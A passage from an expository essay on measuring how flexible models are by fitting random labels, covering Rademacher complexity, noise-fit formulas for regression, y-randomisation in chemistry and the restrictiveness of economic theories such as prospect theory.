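The definition uses the best rule in the class, but an experiment uses whichever rule training finds. Bartlett and Mendelson warned that finding the best rule is hard for interesting classes. Becker and colleagues treat the accuracy of their random-label output layer as an estimate of Rademacher complexity. They call exact evaluation intractable and rely on ordinary training. The trained rule can't beat the best one on any labelling, so its average agreement with the random labels is a lower bound on the complexity.

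The randomness of the labels is a smaller problem. By an inequality in Bartlett and Mendelson's paper, a single random labelling of 60,000 examples gives the complexity to within about 0.011 in at least 95% of cases, provided that someone can find the rule that best fits those labels. Using more labellings would not help if the training procedure always fails to find that rule.

A high measured fit therefore establishes that the class has high capacity, while a low one may only mean that the training failed. Zhang and colleagues ran into such a case with AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random labels. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the training failed to converge on random labels, yet on the real labels the same recipe still reached 100% on the training images and 77% on new ones. Anyone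 who took the failure as a sign of low complexity and put a value near 0 into the bound would have expected almost no errors on new images, not 23%. (The bound above is for two classes, so this isn't a strict counterexample.)

Two terms keep the possibilities apart. Representational capacity is the set of rules that a model can express with some setting of its parameters. Effective capacity is what a training procedure can reach. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define it as a set:

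$$EC(\mathcal A) = \{\, h \mid \text{there is a data set } \mathcal D \text{ such that } h \in \mathcal A(\mathcal D) \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the model together with its training procedure, for instance a particular network trained for 100 passes with a given step size. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal A(\mathcal D)$ is the set of rules it can produce from the data set $\mathcal D$. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, also point out that an optimiser may reach only part of the class, which would make the effective capacity smaller than the nominal one.

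By this definition, effective capacity depends on both the model and its training recipe, and the experiments support that definition. AlexNet's ability to fit noise depended on weight decay, although Zhang and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 networks fitted random labels with or without it. Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network fitted far more noise after 200 passes than after 34, with the same number of parameters. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), which measures how many examples networks can fit under realistic training, lists the factors that matter as the optimiser, the regularisers (devices such as weight decay), the architecture, the size and the data. The line between model and recipe isn't sharp, since weight decay is equivalent to a limit on the size of the parameters, and one could equally say that it shrinks the model class.

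Taken literally, the set definition is broader than what a randomised-label test measures. The test measures how well one procedure fits random labels on one collection of inputs, whereas the set includes every rule that the procedure could reach from any data set. A limit on passes hardly restricts this set, because a data set that lists every picture a hundred times would give the network a hundred times as many adjustments in the same number of passes.

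### Penalties from flipped labels

Statisticians used the fit to random labels to choose between classes of increasing size well before anyone tried it on large networks. A larger class that contains the smaller ones always fits the training data at least as well, so statisticians usually add a penalty for complexity to the training error and pick the class with the lowest total. Penalties based on the VC dimension have to hold for every possible distribution of the data, which makes them too harsh for most distributions.

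Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed computing the penalty for a class of rules from the data. His Rademacher penalty attaches a random sign to each example, averages the signed errors of each rule, and takes the largest absolute value of these averages. He showed that it can be computed by minimising the training error on a randomly relabelled sample. He writes that a reasonable class should separate the positive examples from the negative ones when the labels are correct and fail to do so when they are random.

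In *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, Lozano tested the method on an artificial problem whose best rule can be computed exactly. The target divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals with alternating labels, and noise flipped 20% of the labels. Lozano flipped each label with probability one half, found the best rule for the new labels and the best rule for their opposites, and used the larger of the two values as the penalty. Averaged over ten trials, the method chose rules with lower true error than a VC-based penalty did for samples of up to about 1,300 examples, and rules with about the same error for larger samples. It matched cross-validation up to about 900 examples and did better than it on larger samples.

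These results are encouraging but narrow. The cross-validation used a single split with 10% of the data held out, which is a weak baseline. Lozano also added the penalty to the training error once, while Koltchinskii's guarantee requires adding it twice, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the rule that performed well.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, found a version that needs no random numbers. Their maximum discrepancy is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between the error on the first half of the data and the error on the second half. To compute it, one flips every label in the first half, leaves the second half alone, and trains on the result:

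$$\text{maximum discrepancy} = 1 - 2 \times \text{lowest error on the half-flipped data}$$

When half the labels are flipped, any real pattern holds in one half of the data and is reversed in the other, so it no longer helps a model fit the labels. The penalty formula is the same as for random labels. A lookup table fits the half-flipped data perfectly and gets the maximum penalty of 1. A randomised version of the method averages over many random sets of flips.

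Bartlett and colleagues liked the method because the program that fits the real data can also compute the penalty. If the program only searches part of the class, they argue, the guarantee still applies to that part. This would avoid the problem of imperfect training, but only if the program finds the best rule within the same part of the class whatever the labels are. AlexNet's behaviour with weight decay suggests that we can't assume this for neural networks. *Structural Risk Minimization and Rademacher Complexity for Regression* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2012) later extended both kinds of penalty from labels to numerical targets.

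### Measuring the capacity of students

The definition also applies to human learners. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson measured the Rademacher complexity of 80 undergraduates in *Human Rademacher Complexity* (2009). Half of the students worked with computer-generated shapes, ranging from spiky to smooth, and half with emotionally positive or negative English words. Each student had three minutes to study a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, each labelled A or B at random, and did not know that the labels were random. The students then did ten sums to clear their short-term memory, after which they classified the same items as A or B. The order was new, and the students were not told that the items were the same. There were ten students for each combination of material and sample size.

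When given five items, nine in ten students found a rule in the random labels. One thought the letter depended on whether a shape "faces" downward, and another thought it depended on whether a word contained a T. Others made up stories to link the words to their letters, such as one about a queen in a meadow and a grenade. When given 40 items, about half the students suspected the labels were random.

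Another 40 students then learned real categories, such as short and long words, from 5 or 40 examples, and Zhu and colleagues tested them on 100 new items. The table combines the two experiments. Overfitting is the average of test error minus training error, calculated from the individual results. Three of the four complexities are worked back from the published bounds.

| Material | Items studied | Complexity | Complexity from blind guessing | Average overfitting | Bound on overfitting |
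|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| Words | 5 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Shapes | 40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Words | 40 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Blind guessing scores above zero because Zhu and colleagues use the absolute value of the agreement, so worse-than-chance agreement also counts as a fit. With 40 shapes, the students scored barely above blind guessing, so they had learned almost none of the labels. Words were easier to fit than shapes at 10, 20 and 40 items, presumably because people know much more about words and can find a connection between almost any of them.

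Overfitting rose with complexity, as the theory would suggest. However, most of the contrast is between 5 items and 40, and people would overfit less with more examples under almost any theory. Comparing words with shapes at the same sample size gives better evidence. All five students who learned word length from five examples got every training item right but misclassified about half of the new words. One of them had decided that the category was "things you can go inside".

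Zhu and colleagues report that the 95% bound held for all 40 students. But for 22 of them, the bound on the test error was above 1, so it could not have failed. Only the results for the other 18, all of whom had studied 40 items, tested the bound.

Zhu and colleagues take the same shortcut as the tests on networks by assuming that each student uses the best rule available to them. They also assume that all students have the same set of rules. They acknowledge that instructions, motivation and study time affect the result, so the experiment measured the effective capacity of students given three minutes and a sheet of paper.

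## Models with few parameters

For most models, the only way to find out how much noise they fit is to run a randomised-label test. For linear regression, algebra gives the average result in advance. Suppose that a model has an intercept and *p* predictors, which are numerical inputs with a coefficient each, and that least squares fits it to *n* examples. Averaged over every possible order of the targets, its training R², which is its noise fit under squared error, is exactly

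$$\text{average noise fit} = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

The targets can have any distribution, as long as they aren't all equal. The predictors must have full rank, which means that no predictor is a weighted sum of the others and a constant. A temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit therefore counts as one predictor.

### Where the formula comes from

1. Subtract the mean from every target and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$. They add up to zero. Their squares add up to *S*, the total squared error of the constant predictor.
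2. Centre the predictors in the same way. Least squares then replaces the list of *u*'s with the closest list that the predictors can produce. A fixed table of numbers $P_{ij}$, the projection matrix, does this, and the share of the squared error that it explains is $R^2 = \frac1S \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, u_i u_j$.
3. Average over all orders of the targets. Each $u_i^2$ averages *S*/*n*. The products of different *u*'s average −*S*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), because all the products, squares included, must add up to zero.
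4. The diagonal entries of the projection matrix add up to *p*. All its entries together add up to zero, because centred predictors can't produce a constant, so the entries off the diagonal add up to −*p*.
5. Putting these together gives

$$\frac1S\left[\,p\cdot\frac{S}{n} + (-p)\cdot\frac{-S}{n(n-1)}\right] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

Geometrically, the centred targets can vary in *n* − 1 independent directions, and the predictors cover *p* of them. On average, shuffled targets vary equally in all these directions. For the line through the eight seedlings, *p* is 1 and *n* is 8, so *p*/(*n* − 1) is one seventh, the value found earlier by going through all 40,320 orders.

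The table shows the results for 101 examples. The last column is the standard deviation across shuffles, which the next part explains.

| Predictors | Average noise fit | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

With 100 predictors and an intercept, the regression has as many coefficients as targets, so it fits every ordering of the targets exactly. With 10,001 examples, the same 100 predictors would have an average noise fit of only 0.01. Whether a model has few parameters therefore depends on the size of the data set.

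A penalty on large coefficients lowers the average noise fit. Suppose that the ten predictors are uncorrelated and the penalty halves every coefficient. The model then leaves half of the deviation in each of its ten directions, and so a quarter of the squared error. Its average noise fit falls to three quarters of its earlier value, from 0.10 to 0.075.

### How far one shuffle can stray

The average is exact, but a single shuffle can land well away from it. The spread depends on the targets and predictors, so there is no equally general formula for it. There is one for targets that are independent draws from a normal distribution. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, derives the same average for this case. (Soch's *p* includes the intercept, so the formula there has *p* − 1 on top.) In the notation used here, the variance that Soch (2025) derives in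 *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R^2) = \frac{2\,p\,(n-1-p)}{(n+1)(n-1)^2}.$$

This is usually a fair approximation for shuffled targets too. For the seedlings it gives a standard deviation of 0.165, compared with 0.170 from the full list of orders. The approximation is less reliable when a few targets or predictor values are extreme.

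With 101 examples and ten predictors, about one shuffle in 20 gives an R² above 0.18, and about one in 20 below 0.04, so a single result of 0.15 is not unusual. The average over 100 shuffles has a standard deviation of only about 0.004, so an average of 0.15 would be strong evidence that the model is more flexible than expected with ten predictors.

A few shuffles can mislead when *p* is small. MOSAIC's *Testing whole models*, a statistics tutorial, shuffles the heights of 898 people five times and regresses them on each person's sex and mother's height. The formula gives an average R² of 2/897, or 0.0022, but all five results were lower, from 0.0003 to 0.0014. With two predictors, the distribution of R² is lopsided and about 63% of shuffles fall below the average, so all five should do so about one time in ten.

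### Repeated inputs put a ceiling on the fit

A lookup table had a noise fit of 1 on the seedlings because no two seedlings had the same age. When inputs repeat, the table can store only one answer for each distinct input, and under squared error the best one is the mean of that input's targets. This makes it equivalent to a linear regression with an intercept and a yes-or-no predictor for all but one of the *g* distinct inputs. Its average noise fit is therefore

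$$\frac{g-1}{n-1}.$$

In *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for normally distributed data in PERMANOVA, a method ecologists use to compare groups of samples on many measurements at once. The model's only input is each sample's group. They simulated 1,000 data sets of pure noise at each of three sample sizes, with five groups and 30 measurements per sample, and the results closely followed the theory. The expected R² is 0.21 for 20 samples, 0.10 for 40 and 0.04 for 100, so a researcher with 20 samples could report that the groups explain a fifth of the variation when they explain none. Using 30 independent measurements instead of one doesn't lower the expected R², but at 20 samples it reduces the standard deviation from 0.126 to 0.024.

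The formula matters most when many people answer the same few questions. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 two-outcome lotteries by stating the certain payment they considered equally good. Permuting the 8,906 answers would give a lookup table with one row per lottery an average noise fit of 49/8,905, or 0.0055. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, count 4,459 answers for the 25 lotteries that involved only gains, which gives 24/4,458, or 0.0054.

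No model that sees only the lottery can fit the training data better than this table, whether the answers are real or permuted. Even an enormous neural network would therefore have an average noise fit of at most 0.0055 on the permuted answers, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it was rigid. On held-out answers the table had a mean squared error of 65.58, largely because different students valued the same lottery differently.

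One remedy is to divide the noise fit by the ceiling. A linear regression on the two prizes and the probability of the first has three predictors and an average noise fit of 3/8,905, or about 0.0003. Dividing this by the ceiling of 0.0055 shows that the regression fits about 6% of what any model could fit.

Another remedy is to average the answers to each lottery first and shuffle the 50 averages among the lotteries. The lookup table now has a noise fit of 1, and the regression has an average of 3/49, again 0.06. The two remedies always give the same average noise fit for linear regression but can differ for other models. Shuffling single answers gives every lottery about 178 answers from the whole pool, so the 50 averages are close together and the model has only small differences to fit. Shuffling the averages does not shrink these differences. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also predict average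 answers when they test theories on synthetic data in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* At that level, prospect theory, a well-known theory of choice under risk, is quite flexible with only three parameters.

The two shuffles also test different hypotheses when used as permutation tests. Shuffling single answers tests whether the answers depend on the lottery at all, while shuffling averages treats the lotteries as the exchangeable units and tests whether a lottery's average is related to its prizes and probabilities. A similar choice arises with voice recordings, where one can shuffle either the recordings or the men who made them.

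### How many labellings a linear classifier can fit

For classification there is an exact count instead of an average R². A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. Let *d* be the number of weights, including the intercept if there is one. The *n* points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. Cover and Efron state that out of the $2^n$ possible labellings, the classifier can then fit exactly

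$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

without error. The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling that the classifier could already fit extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary between the classes can pass through the new point without disturbing the other labels. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one weight, so there are *C*(*n*, *d* − 1) such labellings, and *C*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d* − 1).

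Dividing the count by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labellings that the classifier can fit, which equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With *d* points or fewer, there aren't enough tosses to get *d* heads, so the chance is 1 and the classifier can fit every labelling. With 2*d* points, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails must come up fewer than *d* times, but not both. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the classifier can fit half of the labellings.

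| Points per weight | Share of labellings fitted, 10 weights | Share of labellings fitted, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 3% | almost none |

The drop becomes steeper as the number of weights grows, so Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, calls 2*d* the natural separating capacity. The VC dimension is only *d* because it requires every labelling to fit. A regression with *d* coefficients can generally match only *d* arbitrary numbers, but a classifier can fit more points because it only has to put each one on the correct side of the boundary.

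The threshold rules in the earlier four-point example are a small case of the theorem. They have two weights, one for the input and one for the intercept, and they fitted 8 of the 16 labellings exactly. They could fit the other eight with one error each, so their average agreement with the labels was 0.75. Cover's count includes only exact fits, so the fit to noise, measured by error rate, declines more gradually than the counts in the table.

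Cover extends the result to curved boundaries by counting their degrees of freedom. A straight line in the plane has three coefficients and a capacity of six points. A general conic section, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, has six coefficients and a capacity of twelve.

### When one parameter can fit any labelling

Despite these results, the number of parameters can be a very poor measure of capacity. The sine rule mentioned earlier has only one parameter, the frequency *a*, and outputs +1 where sin(*ax*) is above zero and −1 elsewhere. An exercise from Czech Technical University (2025) places the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, where each possible labelling has a frequency that fits it.

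A frequency of 1,011π fits the labels −1, +1, −1 to the first three points. The 1,011 is the sum of 1, 10 because the first label is negative, and 1,000 because the third is negative. The sum omits 100 because the second label is positive. At the three points, the angles are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine repeats every 2π, so these are equivalent to 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative as required. The method works for any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

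The frequency works as a lookup table, with one decimal digit for each label. An ordinary computer stores numbers to about 16 digits, so the trick works there for only around 15 points. It also fails for some inputs. For example, no frequency gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +1, +1, −1, +1. The first two labels require a frequency between 0 and π/2 (up to full turns), the third narrows this to between π/3 and π/2, and every frequency in that range makes the fourth label −1. A randomised-label test on evenly spaced inputs would therefore show a limited capacity.

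An adjustable frequency has a milder effect in ordinary regression. Suppose 101 evenly spaced measurements are pure normal noise, and an analyst fits a wave with an adjustable height, phase and frequency. Based on the count of three parameters, the average R² should be 0.03. But even if the analyst tries only the 50 frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles over the data, the best fit has an average R² of 0.09.

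Counting parameters can also overstate a model's capacity. A neural network without any non-linear steps may have a million weights, but it computes a linear function of its inputs and can't fit more noise than a linear regression. In an example from economics, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that two models of how people play unfamiliar games were almost equally restrictive, although one has two parameters and the other has one.

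### Small models chosen from many candidates

Searching through 50 frequencies is a form of variable selection, in which an analyst tries many predictors and keeps the best. The final equation may have few parameters, but how well it fits noise depends on how many candidates the analyst tried. Chemists face this problem when they use descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a molecule's structure, to predict a property such as its potency as a drug. They often have far more descriptors to choose from than molecules with known potency.

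To see the size of the effect, suppose a chemist has 21 molecules and a set of descriptors that are independent columns of normal noise. The chemist keeps the descriptor that correlates best with potency.

| Descriptors to choose from | Median R² of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 |

The final equation has one predictor in every row, so *p*/(*n* − 1) is always 0.05. The median in the first row is below this average because the distribution is skewed. Larger equations offer even more choice. A chemist who picks three descriptors out of 100 has 161,700 possible combinations.

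Chemists call the randomised-label test y-randomisation, because *y* is the usual symbol for the target. *y-Randomization and Its Variants in QSPR/QSAR* (Rücker, Rücker and Meringer, 2007) describes it as comparing the original model's R² with that of models built for shuffled targets from the same pool of descriptors and by the same procedure. As with the genes chosen to match diagnoses, the chemist has to select descriptors again for every shuffle. If the best of 100 meaningless descriptors has an R² of 0.33, only about 7 shuffles in 1,000 reach that value when the chemist keeps the same descriptor, but about half do when the chemist searches all 100 again.

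Other chemists often can't repeat this test, because published papers tend to leave out the descriptors that were considered and rejected. In such cases, Rücker and colleagues suggest running the same selection on random numbers instead, which requires knowing only how many descriptors there were. This comparison is stricter because real descriptors tend to be correlated, so a hundred of them offer fewer distinct chances of a lucky match than a hundred independent random columns. When the original pool is available, a chemist can compare the real R² with both benchmarks. An R² above both is good evidence of a real relationship, one below both is no better than chance, and one in between is harder to judge. Rücker and colleagues tested several recently published equations, and some failed.

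### Reading the noise fit of a small model

The result of a randomised-label test on a small model can be checked against *p*/(*n* − 1), which is known in advance. The result should be averaged over many shuffles, with the full procedure, including any selection, run on each one.

When there are many examples per parameter, the formula predicts a noise fit near 0, no better than the constant predictor. A close fit to the real targets then can't be due to absorbed noise. If the measured noise fit is much lower than *p*/(*n* − 1), a strong penalty or a failure in training may be limiting the fit. Repeated inputs may also be the reason when the model isn't linear, so it is worth calculating the ceiling (*g* − 1)/(*n* − 1) before calling the model rigid. Models that can't predict a constant can have a fit below 0. For example, a rule that must value each lottery between its two prizes can't give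 the same value to a lottery that pays at most 10 francs and one that pays at least 20.

A noise fit near *p*/(*n* − 1) suggests that the model fits noise about as well as a linear regression with the same number of predictors, and that the parameter count is a fair guide to its capacity on these inputs.

A noise fit well above *p*/(*n* − 1) suggests flexibility that the parameter count doesn't measure. The usual sources are a search through many variables, settings tuned on the same targets, and parameters, such as a frequency, that change the shape of the curve. Multiplying the noise fit by *n* − 1 gives the equivalent number of ordinary predictors. The wave with three adjustable numbers fits as much noise as nine predictors fixed in advance, and the best of 100 descriptors for 21 molecules fits as much as six or seven.

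## Discounting a good fit by the fit to random targets

A close fit to real data seems less impressive if the model fits random data almost as closely. Economists use this argument against flexible theories of behaviour. Researchers who study the inside of language models use it against probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. The argument has three premises:

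1. The model fits the real data closely.
2. It fits random data almost as closely.
3. The random data resemble what we would have observed if the model were wrong about the real data.

If all three are true, the model would probably have fitted closely even if it were wrong, so the close fit is weak evidence that it is right. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{close fit} \mid \text{model right})}{P(\text{close fit} \mid \text{model wrong})},$$

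and the fit to random data is used to estimate the denominator. A ratio near 1 means that the fit is hardly evidence at all. It doesn't count against the model, though. The lookup table fitted every order of the seedlings' heights, and seedlings do grow.

An experimenter can measure whether the first two premises hold but must use judgement for the third, because a model can be wrong in many ways and may fit some kinds of random data much better than others.

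### Restrictiveness and completeness

In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure how well economic theories fit random data. They call their measure restrictiveness and compute it as follows:

1. Choose constraints that any sensible behaviour should satisfy.
2. Assign a random outcome to every input, subject to those constraints.
3. Fit the theory's parameters to these outcomes and record the remaining error.
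4. Record the error of a simple benchmark on the same outcomes.
5. Repeat many times, and divide the theory's average error by the benchmark's.

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{theory's average error on random data}}{\text{benchmark's average error on random data}}$$

A theory that can fit any permitted data has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that does no better than the benchmark has a restrictiveness of 1. If the benchmark is the best constant and there are no constraints, one minus the restrictiveness is an average noise fit. One of the paper's examples, which meets both conditions, uses linear regression to predict how many households took up microfinance loans in 43 Indian villages. The formula *p*/(*n* − 1) for the noise fit implies a restrictiveness of 0.976 with one predictor and 0.810 with eight, and the simulations gave the same values.

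Completeness measures the fit to real data. It is the share of the possible improvement over the benchmark that the theory achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{benchmark's error} - \text{theory's error}}{\text{benchmark's error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

In the villages, completeness is the training R², which rises from 0.26 with one predictor to 0.36 with eight. Adding seven columns of random numbers instead would raise it by about 0.13 on average, so the extra predictors did no better than noise.

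Economists had compared theories with random data before. In 1987, Stephen Bronars used simulated random choices to measure the power of a test of whether consumers choose consistently. If random choices usually pass such a test, a pass is weak evidence that real consumers choose consistently. In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of real observations it gets right minus the share of all possible data sets it permits.

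Selten's measure counts only exact fits. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show why this matters with two theories about a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One requires the second number to be larger, and the other permits only pairs that fall on the black squares of a fine chessboard. Each permits half of all pairs, but under the chessboard theory every pair is close to a permitted one. The first theory's restrictiveness is about 0.30, and the chessboard theory's is about 0.02. Selten's measure is even less useful for theories with a few adjustable parameters. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that these usually permit a vanishingly small share of all data sets, so the measure treats them all as maximally restrictive.

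Rademacher complexity allows for partial fits, but it shrinks as the sample grows. Ellis and Neff (2026) note in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* that for models of binary choice with finite VC dimension, it always falls to zero in the limit, even when one model permits everything another does and more. With enough data neither model can overfit, but one still rules out more behaviour, and restrictiveness can measure that difference.

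### Prospect theory and play in games

Prospect theory describes how people value gambles. In the version that Fudenberg, Gao and Liang test, a lottery pays $\bar z$ with probability *p* and a smaller prize $\underline z$ otherwise. The theory predicts its certainty equivalent *c*, the sure payment that a person considers equally good:

$$c^{\alpha} = w(p)\,\bar z^{\alpha} + (1 - w(p))\,\underline z^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

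The parameter α sets how quickly extra money loses value to people, γ sets how much they exaggerate small probabilities, and δ sets how optimistic or pessimistic they are overall. If γ is 0.5 and the others are 1, a 5% chance gets a weight of 19%, so a 5% chance of 20 francs is worth 3.73 francs instead of 1. When all three parameters are 1, the theory predicts the lottery's expected value, which is the benchmark.

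The real data are the Zurich students' answers for the 25 lotteries that involved only gains. The random data give each lottery a random average answer under two constraints: the answer must lie between the two prizes, and a lottery that is better in some respect and worse in none must get a higher value. In 1,000 simulations, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.28, so it removed 72% of the benchmark's error on random data. On the students' answers it was 95% complete. (The 2020 preprint by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang has 0.29 and 71%, from 100 simulations.)

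The table gives the results for simpler versions, in which the missing parameters are fixed at 1. The results come from the appendix to a working paper, *Measuring Restrictiveness* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2023).

| Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ, δ | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| γ, δ | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| α, γ | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| α, δ | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| γ | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| δ | 0.68 | 0.26 |
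| α | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The version with α and γ fits the students' answers as well as the full theory does, but fits random data much worse. Adding δ therefore makes the theory more flexible without improving its predictions. The version with γ alone is both more restrictive and more complete than the one with α and δ.

Completeness here is measured on held-out answers, so the 95% isn't the result of overfitting. Prospect theory does predict how other students in the same experiment value these lotteries. It's less clear why it succeeds, since with enough data it would also have predicted most other patterns that satisfy the two constraints. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer restrictive theories partly because those are more likely to keep predicting well in new settings. They cite a study by Andrews and colleagues in which flexible black-box models transferred less well than economic ones.

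The argument also depends on how often the theory fits random data as well as it fits the real answers. This frequency is much like a p-value, and the average of 72% doesn't provide it. If the theory removed 95% of the error for only one random data set in 1,000, its success with the students would be strong evidence despite the high average. The 2020 preprint mentions this comparison as one way to combine the two measures, but leaves the choice to the analyst.

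The cognitive hierarchy model, a theory of how people play unfamiliar games, gave very different results. The least sophisticated players choose at random, the next level picks the best reply to random play, and each higher level replies to a mixture of the levels below. One parameter determines how common each level is. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang test the model on 466 games with three possible actions for each player, and the benchmark gives each action a probability of one third. They restrict the random data so that an action that is always worse than another has a probability of at most one third, and an action that is always best has a probability of at least one third.

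The model removes less than 1% of the benchmark's error on random data (a restrictiveness of 0.992) but 43.6% of the removable error on real data (its completeness), so flexibility can't explain its success. A simpler model, in which everyone replies to random play but makes mistakes, does better still, with a restrictiveness of 0.970 and a completeness of 72.7%.

Part of the contrast with prospect theory comes from the number of inputs. Three parameters can fit 25 numbers much more closely than one parameter can fit the 932 free probabilities in 466 games. Even a one-parameter model chosen without any insight into games would probably have a restrictiveness close to 1.

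### Choosing the random data

Shuffling the students' average answers would be simpler than simulating new ones, but it would often give a lottery a value outside the range of its prizes. Prospect theory can't predict such values, so it would fit the shuffled answers badly and look rigid, but every serious rival would fit them badly for the same reason. The constraints in the simulations remove these absurd cases, so the test measures what the theory rules out beyond what common sense already excludes.

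The 72% also depends on the benchmark. It is a share of the error that remains after predicting each lottery's expected value, which is already a much better guess than a single constant for all the lotteries. A different benchmark would change every theory's restrictiveness, but not the order of the theories on the same set of inputs.

Even with the constraints fixed, the results might depend on how the random data are drawn. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang drew them from 100 distributions close to the uniform one, and the restrictiveness of prospect theory stayed between 0.27 and 0.32. The range was wider in the 2020 preprint, from 0.17 to 0.41. The preprint averaged the ratio of the errors over the random data sets instead of dividing one average error by the other, and its smaller number of simulations may also have widened the range. Dropping the rule that better lotteries get higher values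 raised the published result only from 0.28 to 0.29.

A larger change in the random data has a larger effect. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You draw smooth random functions over a continuous range of lotteries that still satisfy both constraints. The restrictiveness of prospect theory then falls to 0.12, probably because its predictions also vary smoothly. The version with α and γ has a restrictiveness of 0.58, so the finding that δ adds much flexibility still holds.

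The choice of lotteries matters even more. The restrictiveness of the full theory is 0.57 on a set of 18 lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on a set of ten with six possible prizes. Fewer lotteries would normally be easier to fit with three parameters, so the extra prizes must make the theory's assumptions much more demanding. Even among two-prize lotteries, the working paper reports values from 0.04 for a set of three to 0.46 for a set of four. These results suggest that prospect theory is flexible on most two-prize lotteries, but not on lotteries in general.

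### Plausible parameters and flexible procedures

Einsiedler objects that restrictiveness tests a version of prospect theory that nobody believes. The simulations fit the theory with whatever parameter values work best, including values its supporters would consider absurd. Supporters usually expect γ to be well below 1 and α close to 1. On this view, the plausible values are part of the theory, so the second premise may be true of the formula but false of the theory.

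Einsiedler therefore draws the parameters from a distribution based on a meta-analysis of earlier studies, without fitting anything to the students' answers. Predictions from these draws achieve 66% of the completeness of fitted prospect theory. The corresponding figure is 85% for expected utility, which corresponds to the version with α alone, and 3% for disappointment aversion, a rival theory. The formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter distributions rule out most of what the formulas allow. With its usual parameters, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

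This is a good answer to the discount, because flexibility can't explain the success of a theory that predicts new answers without any fitting. It does not show that the formula was a good choice, since earlier researchers estimated the plausible values by fitting that same flexible formula. Einsiedler also counts the two common-sense constraints differently. The random answers must lie within the range of the prizes, but the rule about better lotteries counts as part of the theory. The denominator differs too, so the values can't be compared with 0.28.

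Fudenberg, Gao and You extend restrictiveness to procedures that can produce many different models. They give each procedure a sample of error-free values from a random function and measure its error on 1,000 other lotteries. Two of the procedures use the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a prediction program. One writes it in a single reply with minimal reasoning, while the other, an agent, can first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. On the students' answers, completeness was 0.988 for the single reply and 0.989 for the agent, though the experiment is public, so the language model may have been trained on the data. With samples of 100 lotteries, restrictiveness was 0.328 for the single reply and 0.025 for the agent.

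When the researchers gave both procedures the students' answers, both chose formulas from the family that includes prospect theory in all ten trials. By the discount argument, the agent still deserves much less credit for the same success. The same reasoning applies to the chemist who selects one descriptor out of 100, though it may seem unfair to treat nearly identical formulas differently because of what the procedures would have done with other data.

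A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a poor fit to random data can come from a poor search as well as from a real restriction, as with neural networks that fail to train on random labels. Fudenberg, Gao and You acknowledge this. The restrictiveness of the single reply rose from 0.167 with 50 lotteries to 0.389 with 200, and it was only 0.087 with 100 lotteries and more reasoning. A procedure that gets worse with more data is probably failing to find good formulas.

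### Probes and control tasks

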